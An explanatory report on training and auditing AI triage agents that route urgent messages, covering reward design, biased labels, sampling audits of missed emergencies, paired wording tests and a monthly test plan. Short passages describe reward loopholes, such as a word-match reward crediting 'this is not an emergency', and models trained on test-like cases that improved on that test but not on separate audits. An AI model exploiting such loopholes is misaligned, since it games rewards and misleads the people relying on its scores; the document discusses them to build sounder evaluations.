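In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Using the values from earlier sections, a designer could subtract 200 points for a miss and 5 for a false alarm. This can go wrong if emergencies are far more common in the training set than in the inbox, as they would be if half the training messages came from matched pairs. The table compares an agent that flags everything with the first section's agent, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

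| Average cost per message | Flags everything | First section's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real inbox, 5% urgent | 4.75 | 2.48 |
| Training set, half urgent | 2.50 | 20.25 |
| Training set, half urgent, false alarm costs 95 | 47.50 | 24.75 |

Half the messages in the training set are urgent, so flagging everything scores far better there than telling urgent messages from harmless ones. But flagging everything incurs nearly twice the penalty in the real inbox, which holds 19 harmless messages for each urgent one. Multiplying the training penalty for a false alarm by 19 corrects for this difference. The weighted loss needs the same correction.

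The scoring program also has to identify correct answers. In *MamaReason* (2026), a project to train a clinical model, the reward counts a target as matched if any of its words longer than three letters appears in the response. If the target were "emergency referral", an answer that included "this is not an emergency" would earn the points. A router's reward should instead compare one final label with the correct one. The phrase list in Basu and colleagues' study had the opposite fault. It missed good advice in unexpected words, and as a reward it would have penalised the model for such advice.

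Basu and colleagues suggest that training on hazards might succeed where their steering methods failed, but they did not try it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* likewise proposes rewards based on expected costs and treats its gap of 3.1% to 9.1% as the most that rewards alone could recover. The proposed rewards would encourage models to recommend further consultation when they are unsure, which for a routing agent would mean handing the message to a person.

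### Gains on synthetic and real messages

Apartsin and Aperstein report some of the largest gains from training. In one project, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote 2,799 usable patient-portal messages and labelled each as green, yellow or red. A small classifier trained on them reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 for urgency, while the Qwen model scored 0.295 when prompted to do the same task. F1 combines sensitivity and precision, and macro-F1 averages it over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

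The 0.295 baseline is weak, since random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33. The prompted model had also written the test messages and their labels, so its low score raises doubts about whether the labels were right.

| Task | Test messages | Trained classifier | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency of portal messages | Synthetic | 0.81 | 0.295 |
| Severity after a caesarean | Synthetic | 0.97 | 0.98 |
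| Distress in cancer patients | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Risky medication questions | Real | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In the second row, the trained model did no better than the general model, GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini had also written the messages. The last row is the most useful because patients wrote the test questions. Two reviewers labelled 5,000 forum questions, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra examples of the rare critical ones for training only. A simple classifier trained without these extra examples scored 0.80, so the gain to 0.90 may come partly from the better classifier and partly from the added data.

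A classifier can also have high overall accuracy and still miss many urgent cases. In another of the projects, GPT-4 wrote complaints like those patients give on arrival at an emergency department. The most accurate classifier, at 96%, caught only 59% of the urgent cases, while a much simpler one with 81% accuracy caught 87%. A clinic that chose between them by accuracy would miss about three times as many urgent cases.

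Synthetic tests are easier partly because the same model wrote both the training set and the test. The classifier may learn the ways that model tends to play down a symptom, which real patients don't share. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found a comparable limit in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training older Claude models on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. A designer can make the test harder by having staff write some of the messages with buried signs of urgency, or by using a different model to write the test than the one that wrote the training set.

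### Labels that repeat old decisions

Many organisations would rather train an agent on their own records, which are free and plentiful, using what staff did with each message as the label. But an agent trained on the decisions in Tang's study would learn the staff's preference for greetings and longer messages. It would also apply that preference to every message, while a nurse who reads one short message carelessly may read the next more carefully.

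Weighting misses more heavily does not correct this and could make it worse. Suppose staff overlooked 20 of 100 urgent messages, most of them casually worded. Those 20 are labelled "routine", so the extra weight goes to the 80 that staff recognised, and the agent gets better at finding emergencies that were already easy to see. A test that uses the same labels would not reveal this, and PMR-Bench has the same weakness. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) measures its models against the urgency levels that nurses assigned. The paper calls those levels an imperfect standard and aims only to reproduce routine decisions. That is a reasonable goal, but meeting it would not show that the models are safe.

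Labels based on outcomes avoid some of this. If the patient went to hospital or the charger caught fire, the message was urgent, whatever staff decided at the time. But a patient whom a nurse phoned within minutes may recover completely, and the record will then look like that of someone who was never in danger. It is safer to have experts relabel a sample without seeing what staff did, and to use outcomes as a second source.

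The rewriting method can also counter the bias directly. The designer makes three copies of each urgent message, one with a greeting, one without, and one shortened but still containing the symptom, and labels them all urgent. The designer does the same with harmless messages and labels them routine. Style then no longer predicts the label within this part of the training set. Where experts can state what makes a message urgent, as Noora Health's clinicians could, the designer can use written rules instead of the inherited labels, which may cost less than training.

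## Measuring misses that nobody sees

An organisation that retrains its agent, or changes a rule or a cut-off, can't tell from its ordinary records whether the agent now misses fewer urgent messages. Staff open the flagged messages, so they discover false alarms within hours, but they learn of a miss in the routine pile only if the sender complains, someone gets hurt, or an employee happens to notice it. The organisation can work out an upper limit for the agent's miss rate, but only by reading messages that the agent did not flag. People disagree about whether the rate itself can be known.

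### Why checking flagged messages isn't enough

Jagga and colleagues rely on nurses' reports for their finding that TRACE, Noora Health's rule-based system, has not increased missed emergencies. Noora Health is better placed than most organisations to notice misses because a nurse reads and labels every query. But the nurses can see whether TRACE flagged the message, and the team is still setting up a process to check the nurses' corrections.

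The nurses' reports are consistent with a wide range of missed emergencies. Nurses accepted about 23,500 of TRACE's flags as real emergencies. If TRACE catches 81% of emergencies in daily use, as it did in the test, it has missed about 5,500. If it catches 95%, it has missed about 1,200. The reports could have been the same in either case if nurses overlooked most of the misses, both before and after the change.

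Checking flagged messages more carefully would not show how many urgent messages were missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this with a simple argument. Two months could have identical flagged messages, even if every message in the routine pile was harmless in one month and urgent in the other. Someone who reads only the flagged messages has the same evidence in both months, so no calculation based on that evidence can rule out the worse one.

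Serious errors can go unnoticed among cases marked routine. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, a study by a German hospital team (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026), examined all 2,035 conversations from a public chatbot's first 129 days. Software rated 1,803 of them "good". Clinicians reviewed 45 conversations that the software or users had flagged and confirmed five critical errors. They also read 100 randomly chosen "good" conversations and found four more. At that rate, about 72 of the "good" conversations would contain a critical error, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29 to 177. These errors were in the chatbot's answers rather than in how it routed messages, but the rating software, like a routing agent, had to pick out the few conversations that needed attention.

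### Measures that respond to misses

Overall accuracy can improve while the agent becomes more dangerous. The table compares three agents on the previous example of 100,000 messages, 500 of them urgent. Each miss is weighted at 200 and each false alarm at 5.

| Agent | Misses | False alarms | Overall accuracy | Sensitivity | Average cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 50 | 4,975 | 95.0% | 90% | 0.35 |
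| New agent | 200 | 995 | 98.8% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Flags nothing | 500 | 0 | 99.5% | 0% | 1.00 |

The new agent makes far fewer mistakes in total but misses four times as many emergencies. Average cost per message rises in this case, but it can also stay the same when misses increase. An agent with 150 misses and 995 false alarms would average 0.35, the same as the current agent, so an organisation should always report the number of misses as well.

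The under-triage rate is the share of messages the agent rates too low. Severe under-triage covers only the worst of these, but its definition varies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* defines it as advice two or more levels too low, or any delayed or routine care when the patient needs emergency assessment. By that definition, all 33 emergencies that *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* counts as under-triaged would be severe misses, although each was only one level too low. Definitions also affect comparisons between studies. The under-triage rates in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* range from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest comes from a study that used a stricter definition limited to harm.

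When an agent sorts requests into several levels of urgency, the most important figure is its sensitivity for the top level. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two emergency triage tools on 10,030 hospital records. One was a language model with a prompt, and the other used a statistical model and fixed questions to set the level.

| | Language model | Statistical model |
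|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage, all cases | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Under-triage, most urgent level | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Two or more levels too low, most urgent level | 1.9% | 45.1% |

A hospital that saw only the 13.1% would not know that the language model rated two thirds of the most urgent patients too low. It rated nearly all of those patients just one level too low, though, while the statistical model rated almost half of them at least two levels too low. The triage nurses who set the correct levels could see the patients and their vital signs, which neither tool could, so some of the disagreements may not be the tools' fault. The records also came only from patients the hospital admitted, so the study can't show how either tool would handle people who could safely stay at home.

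### Auditing a random sample

To estimate misses directly, experts can read a random sample of the routine pile without knowing how the agent scored each message. In the example, the current agent's routine pile contains 94,575 messages, 50 of them urgent. A sample of 2,000 would contain about one urgent message on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

Finding none does not mean that there are none. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples with no misses can give a misleading impression of perfect sensitivity. If the true share of urgent messages in the pile is q, the chance that n randomly chosen messages include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

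q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a sample of 2,000 messages, the upper limit is about 0.15%, or 142 misses in the whole pile. The agent caught 450 urgent messages, so its sensitivity could be as low as 450/592, or 76%. If the sample contains one urgent message, the best estimate is 47 misses, but the upper limit rises to about 224 and the lowest plausible sensitivity falls to 67%.

To show that sensitivity is at least 95%, the experts would have to read about 12,000 routine messages without finding a miss. At 28 seconds each, the slowest clinician's typical time in the Sentinel study, that would take 93 hours. Most agents would still fail this test, because even if the pile held only 20 misses, two or three of them would be in the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better if it has to work wherever the misses are. The number of messages to read grows in proportion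 to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses the organisation wants to rule out.

### Reading more of the suspicious messages

An organisation can estimate its misses more accurately if it has some idea where they are. Many agents give each message a score, and misses are likely to be more common just below the cut-off than near zero. Suppose the 9,575 highest-scored routine messages include 45 of the 50 misses, and the other 85,000 include five. Experts read 1,000 messages from each group. Each miss they find in the higher group counts as about 9.6 misses, because they read about one in 9.6 of its messages, and each miss in the lower group counts as 85. A typical audit finds five misses in the higher group and none in the lower one, which gives an estimate of 48 misses in total.

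This estimate would typically be off by about 28 misses, compared with 48 for a simple random sample of 2,000 messages. A random sample would need about 5,500 messages to be as accurate.

Organisations that use such methods have reported similar gains. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Sampling by risk score as well as views put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample, depending on the policy. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), researchers at Australia's central bank took 60 items from each of ten score bands, and the variance of their sensitivity estimate was just over a third of its variance with random sampling. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification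 Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), a related method was more than six times as efficient as random sampling on a commercial classifier that was wrong less than 0.5% of the time.

But score-based sampling is least reliable for urgent messages that the agent is most confident are not urgent. If the 1,000 messages sampled from the low-scored group contain no misses, the upper limit on misses in that group is about 254. That is far more than the limit of 142 for the whole pile after a random sample with no misses. If the low-scored group contained another 50 misses like the customer's remark about pills that "don't get along" with them, more than half of all audits would find none of those 50. An audit that found one would raise its estimate by 85, so the results would also vary widely from month to month.

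Concentrating even more on high scores makes this worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate weighting by score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but very heavy weighting made it 2.9 times wider than moderate weighting did. Their system gives every item at least a small chance of selection, including those with no score.

The confidence score also has to help distinguish wrong decisions from right ones. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their confidence in each decision, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated. Sampling the less confident answers would have found none of these errors. An organisation whose agent gives such ratings could instead sample more messages from senders who wrote again within a day or phoned after getting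 an automatic reply. Those signs don't depend on how the agent read the first message.

### Mistakes by the people doing the audit

When real misses are very rare, an auditor's false alarms can outnumber them. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% violation rate and a reviewer who wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. About half of the apparent violations would then be mistakes.

In the audit of 2,000 random messages, the same error rate would add two false misses to the one real miss. Three apparent misses suggest 142 in the whole pile, nearly three times the true number. If the organisation knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct the estimate with a standard formula that Dobi and colleagues also use:

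true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (reviewers' sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If the measured share is 0.15%, the false alarm rate is 0.1% and the sensitivity is 90%, the true share is about 0.056%, or 53 misses. However, an organisation would have to label thousands of harmless messages to measure such a low false alarm rate accurately. It is easier to have a second expert check every apparent miss, since there will be only a few.

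Reviewers can also overlook real misses, especially when the misses are so rare. An organisation can measure this by planting casually worded urgent messages in the sample and counting how many the reviewers find. It has to leave the planted messages out of the final estimate.

### Paired tests of casual wording

An audit estimates how many messages the agent misses but shows little about why. A paired test checks whether casual wording is the cause. Staff write a plain and a casual version of each urgent message, keeping the facts the same, and the agent sorts both. This table shows an invented result for 200 pairs.

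| | Casual version sent to fast queue | Casual version filed as routine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version sent to fast queue | 145 | 35 |
| Plain version filed as routine | 5 | 15 |

The agent caught 180 of the plain versions (90%) and 150 of the casual ones (75%). The route differed between versions in 40 pairs (20%). Some routes would change even with identical text, so the designer has to run the plain versions twice. If 4% of routes change on the rerun, the wording accounts for about 16 of the 20 percentage points. The agent missed 35 emergencies only in the casual version and five only in the plain version, an imbalance that is unlikely to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point drop in sensitivity is about 9 to 21 points.

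The test also needs harmless messages in both plain and casual wording, because an agent that sent every casual message to the fast queue would catch all 200 casual emergencies. If the agent flags 10 of 200 harmless plain messages and 12 of 200 harmless casual ones, tone has little effect on its false alarms. If it flags 70 of the casual ones instead, it is treating the tone itself as a sign of danger.

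Rewriting a message can change its facts by accident, so someone has to compare each rewrite with the original. For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a physician who had not seen the models' answers reviewed all 60 rewritten messages to check that each kept the same facts and urgency and sounded like something a patient would write.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' decisions with doctors' decisions. Ten physicians judged whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or other resource. None saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after a change of gender or tone. On these cases, the physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and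 that of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, fell by 13.0. The five models tested, which are now old, also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and even more often when the wording changed. A paired test without harmless messages would have missed these unnecessary recommendations.

Newer models may be steadier when a message is reworded. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cases involving ethical choices in medicine. Paraphrasing a case changed the models' decisions no more often than running the same text again. Reversing the ethical content changed them far more often, so the test could detect a change that mattered. However, the paraphrases didn't hide anything, and none of the decisions was about urgency. Testers can run a similar check on a router by removing the danger from some messages and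 confirming that the route changes.

### Written cases, real messages and simulated senders

Written cases, or vignettes, are the easiest tests to control, but the people who write them tend to organize the problem first. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between a patient's first vague message and a clear clinical problem the "preformulation gap". It presents four cases that start with such a message. In one, the patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection only later.

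Three models answered each case, once with no instructions and once with a prompt that told them to ask about urgency before giving advice. With the prompt, none of the first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. Without it, 9 of the 12 did. The other three were all replies to a case that opens with "chest hurt", and they listed emergency signs and asked questions. So a case that opens with a harmless-sounding complaint is a harder test than one that opens with an alarming one.

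In those runs, the patient revealed the important facts on schedule whatever the model asked. Hua and colleagues also tried two of the cases with a language model playing a patient who answered only what was asked. In the vomiting case, before the script made the patient mention skipped insulin, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the prompt and in none of three with it. The prompt had improved the order of the conversation but hadn't made the model more likely to learn the decisive fact. The numbers are very small, and the study had no harmless cases, so it can't show whether the prompt would also cause false alarms.

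Simulated senders can be too helpful. In Heerschap and colleagues' tests of 40 written cases, the simulated patient who talked to the language model gave short, direct answers and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of them. The one who answered the statistical tool's questions could say only yes or no, and said no to any symptom the medical notes did not mention. Real patients forget things and misunderstand questions. The simulated users in SIM-UT were a harder test because they kept playing down their symptoms.

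Real messages avoid these problems. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 messages from American Medicaid patients. Three physicians labelled every message without seeing any tool's prediction and found 165 hazards. Hazards were eight times rarer in the real messages than in the cases physicians had scripted for comparison, and colloquial language was more common (59.1% compared with 19.5%).

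None of the tested systems, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. The best-balanced single tool reached about 59% on each. One system caught 85.5% of the hazards, but for every 1,000 messages it flagged 729 and still missed 12 hazards. These results are far worse than GPT-5's on the epilepsy clinic's messages, which is another reason for an organisation to test an agent on its own inbox.

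Even a set of real messages can leave out buried signals. Basu's team removed messages that were only about refills, billing or appointments before the physicians saw them. Someone who read the refill message too quickly could have removed it then. An audit sample should therefore come from the routine pile, with no screening by topic.

### Working backwards from harm

Tracking what happened to senders is an imperfect test of urgency, though it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a message. Heerschap and colleagues considered using hospital outcomes as their standard but decided against it, partly because prompt treatment can make a real emergency look like a false alarm. Admissions also depend on a patient's other illnesses and on local practice.

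Follow-up can be ambiguous in other ways. In one study covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 53% of patients whom a tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to go, and others may have ignored the advice. None of the studies in that review reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage.

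Outcomes are more useful for finding individual misses than for calculating a rate. A clinic can list patients who went to hospital within a week of writing and reread their messages. A shop can do the same for customers who later reported a fire or an injury, and a gaming platform for players it banned for violence. This can uncover urgent messages that the agent scored near zero, which score-based sampling rarely reaches. This method will not find people who recovered by luck, went to another hospital, or never told the shop what happened.

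### When experts disagree about urgency

Every figure so far depends on someone deciding which messages were truly urgent. Noora Health's two clinicians agreed on 83% of 769 queries, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Jagga and colleagues report a kappa of 0.626, which implies that two people labelling at random, but calling the same shares of queries urgent as the clinicians did, would have agreed about 55% of the time. The clinicians' agreement was 28 percentage points above that, out of a possible 45.

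Raw agreement is especially misleading when urgent messages are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 0.5% of messages as urgent, but only half of the messages each one marks are also marked by the other. They agree on 99.5% of all messages, yet kappa is only about 0.5. In Basu and colleagues' study, three physicians judged whether messages contained a hazard, and their kappa was 0.82 on a version of the measure for more than two reviewers. That is higher than Noora Health's 0.626, but the difference could come from clearer instructions or easier messages as well as better judgement.

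Noora Health got a single standard by letting the senior clinician settle the 130 or so disputed queries, but a different senior clinician's decisions could have led to a different sensitivity. An organisation can show how much this matters by reporting two sensitivity figures, one for messages that every reviewer considered urgent and one that also includes the disputed messages. If the second is much lower, the agent may be missing buried signals, or the reviewers may disagree about what counts as one. Reading the disputed messages together should show which explanation is right.

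Having a language model label the sample would be much cheaper. Pinterest cut its labelling costs by more than 90% this way, but only after checking the model against expert labels, and it still sends a random subsample to people every day. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, GPT-5.2's scores for triage tools' answers correlated only weakly with clinicians' scores, at about 0.19 on average. When GPT-5.2 could see clinicians' reference answers, its correlation on whether the recommended care was appropriate rose from 0.31 to 0.73, but nobody has written such answers for an unread routine pile. A model similar to the agent may also overlook the same messages, and the audit would then wrongly find no problem.

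### Results by language and group

A system can have an acceptable overall miss rate and still miss too many urgent messages from some senders. TRACE's sensitivity in Noora Health's test ranged from 73% for Punjabi queries to 87% for Telugu ones. But the test contained only 11 emergencies in Punjabi, so the 95% confidence interval for that language runs from 45% to 100%, and the differences between languages could easily be due to chance. A test needs about 60 urgent messages in each language to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points.

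Group results can also affect the choice between systems. TRACE and the version with the rules in the prompt caught similar shares of emergencies overall. In high-risk pregnancies, TRACE caught 29 of 32 emergencies and the other version caught 26. In routine pregnancies, TRACE caught 41 of 54 and the other version caught 46. These differences could also be chance, but if they persisted in a larger sample, an organisation might reasonably prefer the system that does better for the patients at greatest risk.

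Paired tests need fewer real emergencies, because the designer can change one detail about the sender and keep everything else the same. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added a single phrase to each case, for example about the patient's housing or insurance, and compared the model's ratings with and without it. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped patients' gender and first name, and ran 500 cases twice without changes to measure random variation. Neither method can replace real messages, because people from different groups may describe the same symptom differently.

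### Retesting after a change

A new model, a revised prompt or a change in the product range can make last month's audit obsolete. Dobi and colleagues found that models' sensitivities differed by more than ten percentage points, and they recheck every update against expert labels. The model can also change without the organisation doing anything. Hua and colleagues' study included "chat-latest", a name that OpenAI can point to a different model at any time. The researchers recommend that test reports state the model version, the date and the instructions the model received.

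Old test messages can still show whether a known problem has returned, but they can't show that a redesigned agent is safe if the designers used them to improve it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the test data did not influence the agent, so once an audit's results have influenced it, the next audit needs new labels.

Staff can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same live messages and reading only the messages that changed queue. Where both versions choose the same queue, they share any mistake, so those messages don't affect the comparison. For example, if 900 messages move up to the fast queue, 12 of them urgent, and 600 move down to the routine pile, 20 of them urgent, the new version misses eight more urgent messages than the old one. Staff can work out this difference without knowing how many urgent messages either version misses in total.

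Designers should run each test message several times, because one good answer may be luck. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94% of questions when asked twice, and Grok 4.1 did so for 85%. But consistent answers can still be unsafe. Heerschap and colleagues' statistical tool chose the same urgency level in all 20 runs of every case but under-triaged more than twice as often as the language model.

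### A minimum test plan

An organisation that receives about 100,000 messages a month could use the following plan. The sample sizes come from the examples above and should change with message volume and the harm a miss could do.

1. **Write down the standard.** Before seeing any results, managers and experts define each urgency level by how soon someone must act. They also set the highest miss rate they will accept and decide what they will do if the agent exceeds it.
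2. **Test the wording before launch.** Staff write 200 urgent messages and 200 harmless ones, each in a plain and a casual version, in the languages their senders use. An expert checks every pair, and the agent sorts each version at least three times.
3. **Try the agent on real messages.** The agent sorts a few weeks of messages without affecting how staff handle them. Two experts independently label an unscreened sample, and a third settles disagreements.
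4. **Audit the routine pile every month.** Experts read 1,000 messages from just below the cut-off and 1,000 from the rest, with some planted urgent messages among them. A second expert checks every apparent miss.
5. **Trace harm back to the first message.** Staff look for earlier messages from anyone who was later injured, defrauded or taken to hospital, and record how the agent scored them.
6. **Retest after every change.** Staff compare the old and new versions on live messages, repeat the wording test, and start a new series of audits.
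7. **Publish the uncertainty.** Each report gives the number of misses found, the upper limit, and results by language and group, along with the model version, prompt and date.

The monthly audit would take about 16 hours at 28 seconds per message. If a year of audits found no misses among 12,000 low-scored messages, the upper limit on misses in that group would fall from 254 a month to about 21, provided that neither the agent nor the mix of messages had changed.

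A clinic with 1,000 messages a month doesn't need to sample. Its routine pile would hold about 946 messages, and one person could read them all in less than eight hours.
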